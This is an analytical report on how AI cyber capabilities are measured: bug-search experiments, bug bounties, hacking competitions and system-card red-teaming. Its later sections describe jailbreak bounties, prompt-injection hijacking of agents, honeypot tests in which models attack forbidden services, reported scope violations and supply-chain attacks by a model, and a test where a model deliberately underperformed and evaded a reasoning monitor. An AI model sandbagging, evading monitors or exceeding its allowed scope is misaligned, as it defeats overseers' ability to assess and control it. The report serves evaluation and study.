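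The formula also assumes that the searches are independent. If one model specialises in memory errors and the other in faulty certificate checks, they will share few flaws and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they add to each model's total but rarely match. So does treating two differently worded reports of the same flaw as separate flaws. If every issue had the same one-in-six chance of appearing in each run, Echo's 121 issues would imply about 290 in total, but many of the 121 may not be real flaws.

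Finally, the code must not change between searches. If maintainers fix everything the first model found before the second one starts, as Mozilla largely did with Firefox, the two models' findings won't overlap and the formula can't be used.

### One model with four search methods

In December 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that varied the search method while keeping the code and the model fixed. It concerned logic bugs, in which a program breaks an invariant, a rule that it should always follow but that programmers often leave unwritten. The researchers chose 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli.

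Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes how researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each bug was fixed and asked it for inputs that would expose the bug. They counted a bug as rediscovered if an input made the old and fixed versions of the program behave differently. The model had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs in each, and one success was enough. In the blind trials it had only the code, while in the informed trials the researchers also told it which rule the program broke.

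| Method | Bugs rediscovered blind | Bugs rediscovered when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review (reading code and testing suspicions) | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs (arguing step by step that code obeys its rules) | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (working out which inputs reach which parts of the code) | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing (running the program on large numbers of generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |

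Without hints, the same model found from none to 11 of the 21 bugs. The researchers also tried blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The older Opus 4.5 did better with code review than Mythos 5 did with fuzzing, so a comparison that let each model use a different method could rank them in the wrong order.

Telling Mythos 5 the rule the code was supposed to follow helped almost as much as a good method. With the rule, the model found 20 bugs instead of 11 using code review, and 21 instead of 8 using informal proofs. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the code was supposed to do, and Anthropic's researchers say that working this out from the source code alone remains a challenge. Symbolic execution scored low for a different reason. When told the rule, the model spotted 13 of the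 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

Fuzzing can work well for language models. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system in which a model writes the rules it infers into the program as automatic checks. A fuzzer then looks for inputs that break those checks, instead of waiting for the program to crash. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other leading AI agents while using widely available models. The two results don't conflict, because these bugs differ from Anthropic's, but both suggest that the number of bugs found can depend as much on the search method as on the model.

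Anthropic's test treats a successful input as a sign that the model reasoned correctly about the broken rule. With 1,000 inputs per run, a model might sometimes expose a bug by luck, but this was probably rare, since fuzzing found nothing in the blind trials.

A more serious limit is that the score covers only known bugs. An AI judge checked the runs' other findings, removed duplicates, and counted 316 more bugs in the same old versions of the software. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A model that found many of these but few of the original 21 would have scored low on the benchmark.

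### Whether the models remembered the bugs

The 21 bugs were public, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have inflated the scores. To check, the researchers asked each model about every bug without showing it the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it also claimed to remember made-up bugs about as often. Opus 5 and the later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs that were public by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 more recent bugs.

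The newest models therefore knew about nearly half the benchmark in advance. To see whether this explains their scores, one can look at the nine bugs that no model recognised. Subtracting the results for those nine from the totals gives the results for the other twelve:

| Model | Found among the 12 recognised by some model | Found among the 9 recognised by none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
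| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 10 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the recognised bugs and 56% of the others. Memory may have helped, but the gap of 27 percentage points isn't a reliable measure of how much. Opus 4.5, which recalled none of the bugs, also found more of the recognised bugs (33%) than of the others (11%). The bugs that newer models remember may be easier, or they may be better known because they are easier to explain.

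The newer model also found more of the nine unrecognised bugs, five compared with one for Opus 4.5. This suggests a real gain in skill, although nine bugs are too few to measure it well. The recall check could also miss some contamination, because a model might recognise a piece of code without being able to describe the bug when asked.

### Two OpenAI models on the Linux kernel

OpenAI searched a much larger target, the Linux kernel, with two models. The number of flaws with root exploits rose from 166 in July 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 948 in October, with GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI discusses the difference under the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities".

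The budgets were different, but we can roughly correct for this because ENTER.CO reports that the July search cost $513,690. That is about $3,090 per exploited flaw, compared with about $1,280 in October. If GPT-6 Cyber had found flaws at a constant rate, it would have exploited about 400 on the July budget, or 2.4 times as many as Sol. Its advantage at equal cost could be larger, because searches usually find flaws faster at the start. On this evidence, the bigger budget accounts for some of the nearly sixfold increase, but probably not all of it.

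The remaining difference may not come entirely from the model. OpenAI may have improved its harness between July and October, and developers constantly add to the kernel and repair it. GPT-6 Cyber couldn't find any July flaws that maintainers had already fixed by October, which would make its result more impressive. API prices also differ between models, so equal spending doesn't necessarily buy equal numbers of tokens.

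The published comparison includes the general model Sol but not GPT-5.6-Cyber, which would have been a closer match for GPT-6 Cyber because both are specialised. TechRadar mentions that an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, developed 24 such exploits. Because its budget isn't given, that figure shows only the direction of change.

Because one company ran these searches, it could use a similar procedure and the same definition of an exploited flaw. That makes the comparison more informative than one between OpenAI's total and Anthropic's. It doesn't show how either OpenAI model compares with Claude, because Anthropic hasn't run its models through OpenAI's pipeline.

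### Reproducing the bugs that Anthropic showcased

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described in detail several bugs the model had found. The oldest, according to Anthropic, was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server that the model also turned into a working remote attack. Two security companies, AISLE and Vidoc Security, then tried to find the same bugs with publicly available models.

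*AI agents vs code vulnerabilities* notes that AISLE published its results on the day of Anthropic's announcement. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave a range of models the sections of code that contained the bugs. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models he tested on the FreeBSD code found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results on the OpenBSD bug varied much more. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole published attack in a single run and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers, while Qwen3 32B judged the code to be sound.

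Vidoc gave its models less help. It ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source harness, and named the file that contained each bug but not the function. The model under test first divided the file into sections, and a separate agent then searched each one. For the FreeBSD file, the plan had 42 sections, and the flaw was in a section of 58 lines. The agents could also read other files. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gives the results of three runs per model:

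| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| Botan, a cryptography library | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" here means that the run was informative but did not identify the bug. The closest run on wolfSSL flagged a missing check in the right place but predicted that it would cause a wrong length or a crash. The real flaw lets the library accept an unsuitable algorithm for a given key.

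Three runs are too few to measure reliability precisely. A model that finds a bug half the time has a one-in-eight chance of missing it in all three runs, so GPT-5.4 may be able to find the OpenBSD bug despite missing it each time. Three successes also don't show that Opus 4.6 would always find it.

The main objection to both studies is that someone had already done most of the search. Operating systems contain thousands of files, and Mythos Preview had to discover which ones were faulty. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, or under $20 per run. Vidoc paid a similar amount, less than $30, to scan each file, but it already knew which files to scan. Maintainers had already fixed the bugs that Anthropic showcased, so those bugs may also be simpler than the thousands it kept secret.

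One reply is that a defender could scan every file. Scanning 1,000 files at $30 each would cost $30,000, which many companies could afford. Fort similarly argues that many adequate searchers covering everything will find more vulnerabilities than one brilliant searcher that has to guess where to look.

This argument depends on the rate of false alarms, and AISLE's own results count against the small models. When Fort showed them the repaired FreeBSD code, only GPT-OSS-120b and, to some extent, Qwen3 32B recognised that it was safe. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in every run. Flagging the original code is weak evidence of skill if the model also flags the repaired version. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a model that flagged every faulty function and 20% of the sound ones would produce about 2,000 false alarms along with the ten real flaws. Fort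 concludes that the critical part is the system that checks the findings. Vidoc also stresses validation, but it doesn't report how many false findings its agents made in the other sections of each file.

Another company, Semgrep, got a very different result. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes how Semgrep ran several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in the Claude Code harness and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs. No model identified either bug in any trial, and most still failed when Semgrep named the function.

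Vidoc and Semgrep tested the same two models on the same two bugs, and both told the models which file to search. Opus 4.6 found both bugs every time in Vidoc's test and neither in Semgrep's. A likely reason is that Vidoc split the file and gave each section its own agent, although the harness and prompts also differed. Public models may therefore be able to find such bugs despite Semgrep's results, but a user with an ordinary prompt might not match Vidoc's.

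Searches for unknown flaws avoid the problem of testers already knowing where the flaw is. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that in April 2026 the security company Forescout tested 50 models and used AI agents to find four new flaws in OpenNDS, a widely deployed networking program. Forescout's researchers had missed one of them when they examined the code by hand. Public models could therefore help find new bugs as well as confirm old ones, though Forescout's Rik Ferguson said they might not match the scale, speed and quality of Mythos.

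Neither AISLE nor Vidoc reproduced the attack, which was the most difficult part of the FreeBSD result. The flaw lets an attacker write only about 304 bytes beyond the end of a buffer, but the attack needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview solved this by spreading the attack over 15 network requests. AISLE's models suggested other approaches that its researchers considered workable, but a plausible plan is much weaker evidence than a working exploit. Vidoc didn't attempt the attack. Both studies challenge the claim that only Mythos Preview could find such bugs, but they leave its lead in exploiting them largely untested.

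## Bug bounties and hacking competitions

The software's owner decides which findings count in a bug bounty, and the organisers decide in a competition. Bounties and competitions therefore give outsiders some check on providers' claims about how well their AI can hack, but the results depend on much more than the AI.

### Three kinds of bounty

Some people and companies use AI to find flaws in other firms' software and collect the rewards. Their earnings depend partly on the AI's skill, but also on which programmes they enter, what those programmes pay, how often rivals report the same flaws first, and how much work people put into picking targets and checking reports.

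AI providers also pay outsiders to report flaws in the providers' own products, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. These payments reflect the security of a provider's websites, apps and servers, not how well its models hack, and the people who find the flaws may not use AI.

Providers run separate bounties for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. The number of rewards depends on the strength of the safeguards, but also on whom the provider admits, which topics it includes and how complete a jailbreak must be.

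Even within one programme, a rise in paid reports can have several causes. Suppose Birch, one of the invented providers from earlier, runs a bounty on products that contain 100 flaws. Twenty researchers take part, and each has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw. Birch pays only for the first report of each flaw, so it expects to pay for 100 × (1 − 0.99^20), or about 18. The next year it pays for 36. Any of three changes could explain this:

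| Change from the first year | Reports received | Paid | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| The products contain 200 flaws | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 45 researchers take part | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| Better pay makes researchers search longer, raising each one's chance to 2.2% | 44 | 36 | 8 |

The products may have become weaker, the programme may have grown, or the pay may have improved. Birch could also have added products to the bounty, which would bring in more flaws without making any product weaker. The share of duplicate reports is a useful clue, since it is about a tenth when there are more flaws to find but nearly a fifth when researchers search harder for the same flaws. The difference would be less clear in practice because some flaws are much easier to find than others.

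### XBOW's rise on HackerOne

In June 2025, an AI tool from the security company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other organisations. According to The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025), this was the first time a company's AI product had done so. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, also claimed that the tool ranked first worldwide for the second quarter of that year.

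The leaderboard ranked hackers by reputation points. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker earns 7 points when a programme accepts a report. A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. A hacker who submits many reports can therefore outrank one who finds more severe flaws. Twenty reports that each earn a top bounty bring 1,140 points, while 100 that each earn a slightly below-average bounty bring 2,200.

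XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the status of 1,044 of them:

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, mostly without a fix) | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Programmes had accepted 433 of XBOW's submissions, or 41%. XBOW wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own breakdown contradicts this. Some of the reports marked "informative" may describe real flaws, because XBOW says many went to programmes whose rules exclude certain kinds of flaw.

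Of the 885 reports that owners rated over 90 days, a third were high or critical and most of the others were medium. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins said tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. CyberScoop gives XBOW a "reputation score" of about 17. Hackers start with 100 reputation points, so this is almost certainly XBOW's Impact score, which HackerOne defines as the average reputation earned per bounty. That is close to the 15 points that a slightly below-average bounty earns.

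People did important work before and after each search, although XBOW described the tool as needing no human input. They built a system for picking promising targets and sorted through the programmes' rules partly by hand. XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers adjusted the system. Automatic checks removed many false alarms, for example by opening a website in a browser to see whether an injected script ran.

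The rank therefore belonged to a product and the staff behind it. In its account of the climb, XBOW didn't name the language models it used, so the result can't be credited to any AI provider. The bounties also brought in less than the tool cost to run. In August 2025 HackerOne began listing individuals separately from AI-powered groups, as it explained in *Hacking in the Age of AI*.

### What providers pay for

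Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pay bug bounties for different things, under different rules. Anthropic updated the terms of its security bounty in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for AI-specific safety problems in March, alongside its older one for ordinary security flaws. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the new bounty's top reward, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* describes Google's scheme. The terms for jailbreaks come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and from OpenAI.

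| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | – | One payment per underlying cause |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and other abuse | $7,500 | A hijack must work at least half the time |
| Google, AI products | Flaws in which interaction with an AI model plays an integral part | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Rewards vary by product tier |
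| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $35,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $50,000 | Private programme |

These restrictions affect the counts. Anthropic was working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in its coding tool, Claude Code, and warned that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. The number of paid reports about the prompt could therefore fall almost to zero before Anthropic had fixed any of the bypasses.

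OpenAI's threshold excludes some attacks that would be dangerous in practice. If text planted by an attacker hijacks a user's AI agent 40% of the time, a report of the attack doesn't qualify, but an attacker who tries five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Google's reward for the same flaw can vary by product. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for similar attacks in a standard one.

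OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of prompts, from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 and then up to $25,000 in earlier rounds. OpenAI's higher reward doesn't show that its safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's, since a provider may raise a reward because jailbreaks have become harder to find or because it wants more people to look.

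Outsiders can't count the successful jailbreaks in Anthropic's programme, because participants aren't allowed to reveal even those Anthropic has fixed. The two jailbreak bounties in the table cover only biology. Anthropic has opened another bounty for cyber jailbreaks of its model Fable 5, but says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

### The strain on bounties in 2026

In January 2026, the maintainer of curl closed its bounty after receiving 20 reports in three weeks, none of which described a real vulnerability. Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles* reports that about 5% of curl's submissions in 2025 were valid, and that volunteers spent half an hour to three hours checking each false report. At those rates, they spent roughly 10 to 57 hours on false reports for every valid one.

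HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March. Software companies funded the programme, which had paid more than $1.5 million for work on open-source security since 2012, with 80% going to discoveries and 20% to repairs. HackerOne said AI-assisted research had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The programming platform Node.js had relied on the programme since 2016, so it had to stop paying bounties too, according to its announcement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

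The Internet Bug Bounty was still closed to new reports in May, and HackerOne had cut what it paid for old ones. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, lists the changes:

| Severity | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $597 | $68 |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 |
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 |

A hunter who reported one critical, two high and four medium flaws would have earned $25,480 at the old rates and $5,463 at the new ones. HackerOne said the rates adjust automatically to sponsors' contributions. A hunter's income could therefore fall because sponsors contributed less, even if the hunter's skill and tools stayed the same.

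Other programmes limited who could submit reports and what they could earn. From 27 July, GitHub (2026) offered $10,000 for a critical flaw in its public programme and at least $30,000 in its new invitation-only programme. It also limited researchers without a good enough record to four initial reports. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty because most automated submissions were invalid, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026).

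Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that poor AI-written reports had disappeared by the spring and that curl now received "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", nearly all made with AI's help. Better models may explain this, but curl had also stopped paying for reports, which removed a reason to send weak ones. Good reports still take time to check, and many describe the same flaw. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicates.

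Counts from before and after these changes aren't directly comparable. Google's open-source bounty may record few new product flaws after October even if Google's software has as many as before. GitHub's share of valid reports may rise simply because newcomers can submit fewer. Ranking rules have also changed. HackerOne's *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program* gives points for the first five duplicates of a flaw, and Microsoft planned to replace points with bounty money on its leaderboards from July 2026, so XBOW's 2025 rank can't be compared directly with a place on these newer lists.

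### Competitions against people

Competitions avoid several of these problems, because entrants usually face the same tasks within the same time limit. The challenges are also new, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Human entrants provide a baseline that most benchmarks lack.

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025:

| Competition | Claude's place | Challenges solved |
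|---|---|---|
| College network defence, qualifier | 10th of 28 | – |
| PicoCTF, aimed at high-school students | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| AI vs Human CTF | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| College network defence, regional | 6th of 9 | – |
| PlaidCTF | – | 0 |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | – | 0 |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

Claude did well in easier contests and solved no challenges in the two hardest CTFs, although about 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF, one of the two, also solved none. Claude's PicoCTF ranking looks better than it otherwise would because many teams hardly took part. Claude placed in the top 3% of all teams, but in the top 5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one challenge.

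The length of a contest can change the ranking, much as a token budget can. In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th.

Claude and the human teams also sometimes had slightly different tasks. In the defence qualifier, the organisers' attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. In the regional round, Claude didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras.

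Palisade Research and the practice site Hack The Box held the AI vs Human CTF in March 2025. Its results show how much a rank can depend on speed. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that four AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The top four AI entries came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd. The best of them was in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or about the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge.

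Anthropic's entry started 32 minutes late because the researcher running it was moving flats. The company estimates that if it had started on time, it would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. But two AI teams finished above 22nd in Shapira's standings, so the two accounts may use different rankings. Either way, the delay lowered Claude's rank by several places without changing what the model could solve.

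### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. Seven automated systems searched more than 54 million lines of open-source C and Java code, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The contest required systems to find, prove, report and repair flaws, so the system that found the most didn't necessarily win.

Planting flaws lets the organisers calculate what share the entrants missed, which is impossible in an ordinary search of real software. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the 2024 semifinal, the figures were 37% and 25%. Some of the increase could come from differences between the two sets of flaws.

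The 86% is the share of flaws found by at least one of the seven systems, not any single system's score. If each system had found a quarter of the flaws, independently of the others, the seven together would have found about 87% (1 − 0.75^7). Systems tend to find the same easy flaws, so their individual rates were probably higher than a quarter, but the combined figure doesn't show how much higher.

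The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They provided patches for 11 of these, or 61%, compared with 80% of the planted ones they found. Planted flaws may be easier to repair, but 18 cases are too few to be sure.

The average computing cost was about $152 per competition task, not counting the work of the engineers who built the systems. This figure can't be compared with the $704 per reproduced flaw in OpenAI's Linux search, because a task isn't the same as a flaw.

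### Why competitions rank systems and teams

Team Atlanta, which included researchers from universities and Samsung, won the AI Cyber Challenge and its $4 million first prize. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third. The contest compared their complete systems, which combined language models with fuzzing and other program analysis, so better tools could make up for a weaker model.

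The same applies to Anthropic's entries. In PicoCTF, Claude progressed slowest when a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window, and much faster with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. In the defence qualifier, the staff accidentally gave it an outdated tool. Anthropic's account also doesn't specify which version of Claude competed, so the results can't be attributed to a particular model.

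Some entrants use several models at once. Veria Labs beat 687 other teams to win the 2026 BSidesSF contest with a system that runs several models on each challenge and passes useful discoveries between them. The system solved all 52 challenges, but 15 other teams also reached the maximum score, so a tie-break decided first place. To learn which model contributed most, Veria Labs would have to run the system again with one model at a time.

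AI searches can also affect a hacking competition before it starts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, which led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. Nobody demonstrated a working Firefox exploit at the event, and the standings did not reflect GPT-5.5's discovery.

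## Red-teaming reports and risk ratings

In a system card, "red teaming" can mean any of three activities:

- A capability test measures how well the model can hack, ideally with its safeguards off.
- A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get forbidden help from the protected model.
- A scope test measures whether a model with a legitimate task attacks anything that its user placed off limits.

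A single benchmark can serve more than one of these purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, as a measure of the model's ability. OpenAI also used ExploitBench to test Astra with its safeguards in place by trying previously reported jailbreaks, none of which led to a qualifying exploit.

Neither result shows how Astra behaves when an authorised user gives it a permitted task. OpenAI's ExploitGym Honeypot tests this behaviour by placing a forbidden service within a model's reach. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set. According to ETV Bharat, GPT‑6 Cyber left the forbidden service alone in 99.93% of tests without special instructions and in 100% with them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 94.49% of tests without them, so the failure rate fell from 5.51% to 0.07%.

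A failure rate of 0.07% implies at least about 1,300 tests, because a single violation in fewer tests would have given a higher rate. If OpenAI ran about 1,400 tests with the instructions, a perfect result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a search the size of OpenAI's Linux run, which had 2,308 candidates, would produce about five violations. The rate in real use could be lower, since the honeypot is designed to tempt the model, or higher if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests of Astra did find scope violations.

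Some exercises combine the three activities. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested OpenAI's more permissive cyber models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective relays, which is a capability result. According to Help Net Security, the exercise also tested safeguards, with requests that escalated from exploring the network to taking unauthorised control of devices. OpenAI refined the safeguards afterwards.

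### When testers find nothing

Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra before its release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. These criteria cover how much forbidden help a jailbreak produces and how much it weakens the model. Weakening matters because a jailbroken model that answers every question but can no longer write a working exploit is less dangerous than one that keeps its full abilities.

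OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and the company says it added mitigations. Its testers could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The outside companies had less access, although they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI's testers may also have spent more effort or counted less severe jailbreaks.

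A result of "none found" is hard to interpret without knowing how long the testers searched. Suppose a team finds a serious jailbreak once every 400 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 100 hours is e^(−100/400), or 78%, but in 2,000 hours it is under 1%. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the companies spent testing. It estimates that part of its own automated testing took 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is easier to interpret because AISI reported that it took six hours.

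The score also depends on the number of attempts. In one test, OpenAI counts a defence as successful only if the model withstands all n attacks. If the model withstands each attack independently with probability q, it withstands all n with probability q^n. A model that resists 99% of single attacks would withstand ten in a row 90% of the time, but 100 in a row only 37% of the time. More attempts lower this score but raise a pass@k score.

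Capability tests have a different weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly on them. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately missed questions, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it held back in its cyber tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was holding back.

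### The system cards compared

The table compares the cyber tests in several providers' reports. The Google and Meta rows come from Epoch AI, which took one test from each company's report. A dash marks an unknown detail and doesn't mean that the provider withheld it.

| Model | Tests | Who ran them | Hours or runs | Safeguards | Checkpoint | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Six benchmarks, attacks on a browser and an operating system, three outside suites | OpenAI and Irregular | Five attempts per ExploitBench flaw; 41 hours on the browser; up to 12 on the operating system | On for jailbreak tests; not specified for capability tests | Not specified | Product names, configurations, exploit details |
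| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym, RemoteExploitBench, web testing, honeypot, mock power plant | OpenAI and Dragos | – | Permissive access for the power plant | – | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Five tests of its own, plus outside tests | Anthropic and AISI | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Cybench, CyberGym and others | Anthropic | 10 runs per Cybench challenge | – | – | Details of unpatched flaws |
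| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | CyScenarioBench | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta's Muse Spark | CyScenarioBench | – | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI gives the most detail about its expert-led tests of Astra. The experts could supervise the model for safety but couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build. The experts later found that this build lacked some of the protections in the released product, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, so the 41 hours might represent more than 2,600 agent-hours.

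OpenAI doesn't say which checkpoint it used for these capability tests or whether the model could refuse, though for some biology tests it says the results come from a "helpful-only" version. This doesn't matter for ExploitBench, because Astra got full marks. In Sandbox Bench, a new internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. Refusals could account for some of those failures, so the missing details might affect how to interpret the scores.

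The Astra card also explains how OpenAI scores ExploitGym. OpenAI ran an updated version with 869 challenges instead of the original 898, and set a token limit but no time limit. It kept the original rule that the attack must use the intended flaw. If OpenAI scored GPT-6 Cyber the same way, its 48.5% score excludes flags captured through other flaws.

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, appears in reports from all four providers. Irregular told Epoch AI in June that the results were comparable between companies. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark completed none. Astra later averaged 59%, which OpenAI says was 32 points above Sol. Irregular may have changed the test between June and September, and Astra faced only ten challenges, so its lead over Mythos 5 is less certain.

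### When a refusal counts as a failure

GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of tasks on RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on business software. According to Business Today, the targets include the code-hosting platform GitLab and the database PostgreSQL. GPT-6 Astra refused every task, so the 95-point gap results from OpenAI's access policy and doesn't measure the difference in skill.

The test is also small. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, because it couldn't get an exploit to work remotely. A score of 95% with one failure means the test had between 19 and 22 tasks.

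The two models were much closer on tests that Astra attempted. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a web security test, and Astra found 32%. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and Astra scored 42.4%. These gaps are better evidence of the difference in skill, although Astra may have refused some tasks here too.

Astra's refusals came under an access tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests, uses classifiers to screen for harmful content, and later checks for misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level guardrails for approved defenders, but the model still refuses some requests. A second tier, Daybreak Red, gives access to specialised models that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

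The figures below are the shares of requests each model completed. They come from the Astra card, except Sol's results on advanced requests, which come from *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

| Type of request | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
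| Attacking a system to test it | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests | 1.5% | About 2% | – | 3.5% |

Sol completes slightly more exploit and attack requests than Astra with standard access, but fewer with Daybreak Blue. A buyer who tested only the standard versions could conclude that Sol, the older model, was better at this work. The choice of OpenAI model makes a large difference on the advanced requests, of which GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%.

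Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across leading models. *Pentest Tests*, a results table on a personal website, records refusals separately from failures. In one scenario with an unprotected database, a pass-or-fail table would have given four models the same score of zero, although Claude Fable 5 refused, GPT-5.5 was blocked, Gemini 3 Flash ran out of time, and Claude Opus 4.8 tried but failed.

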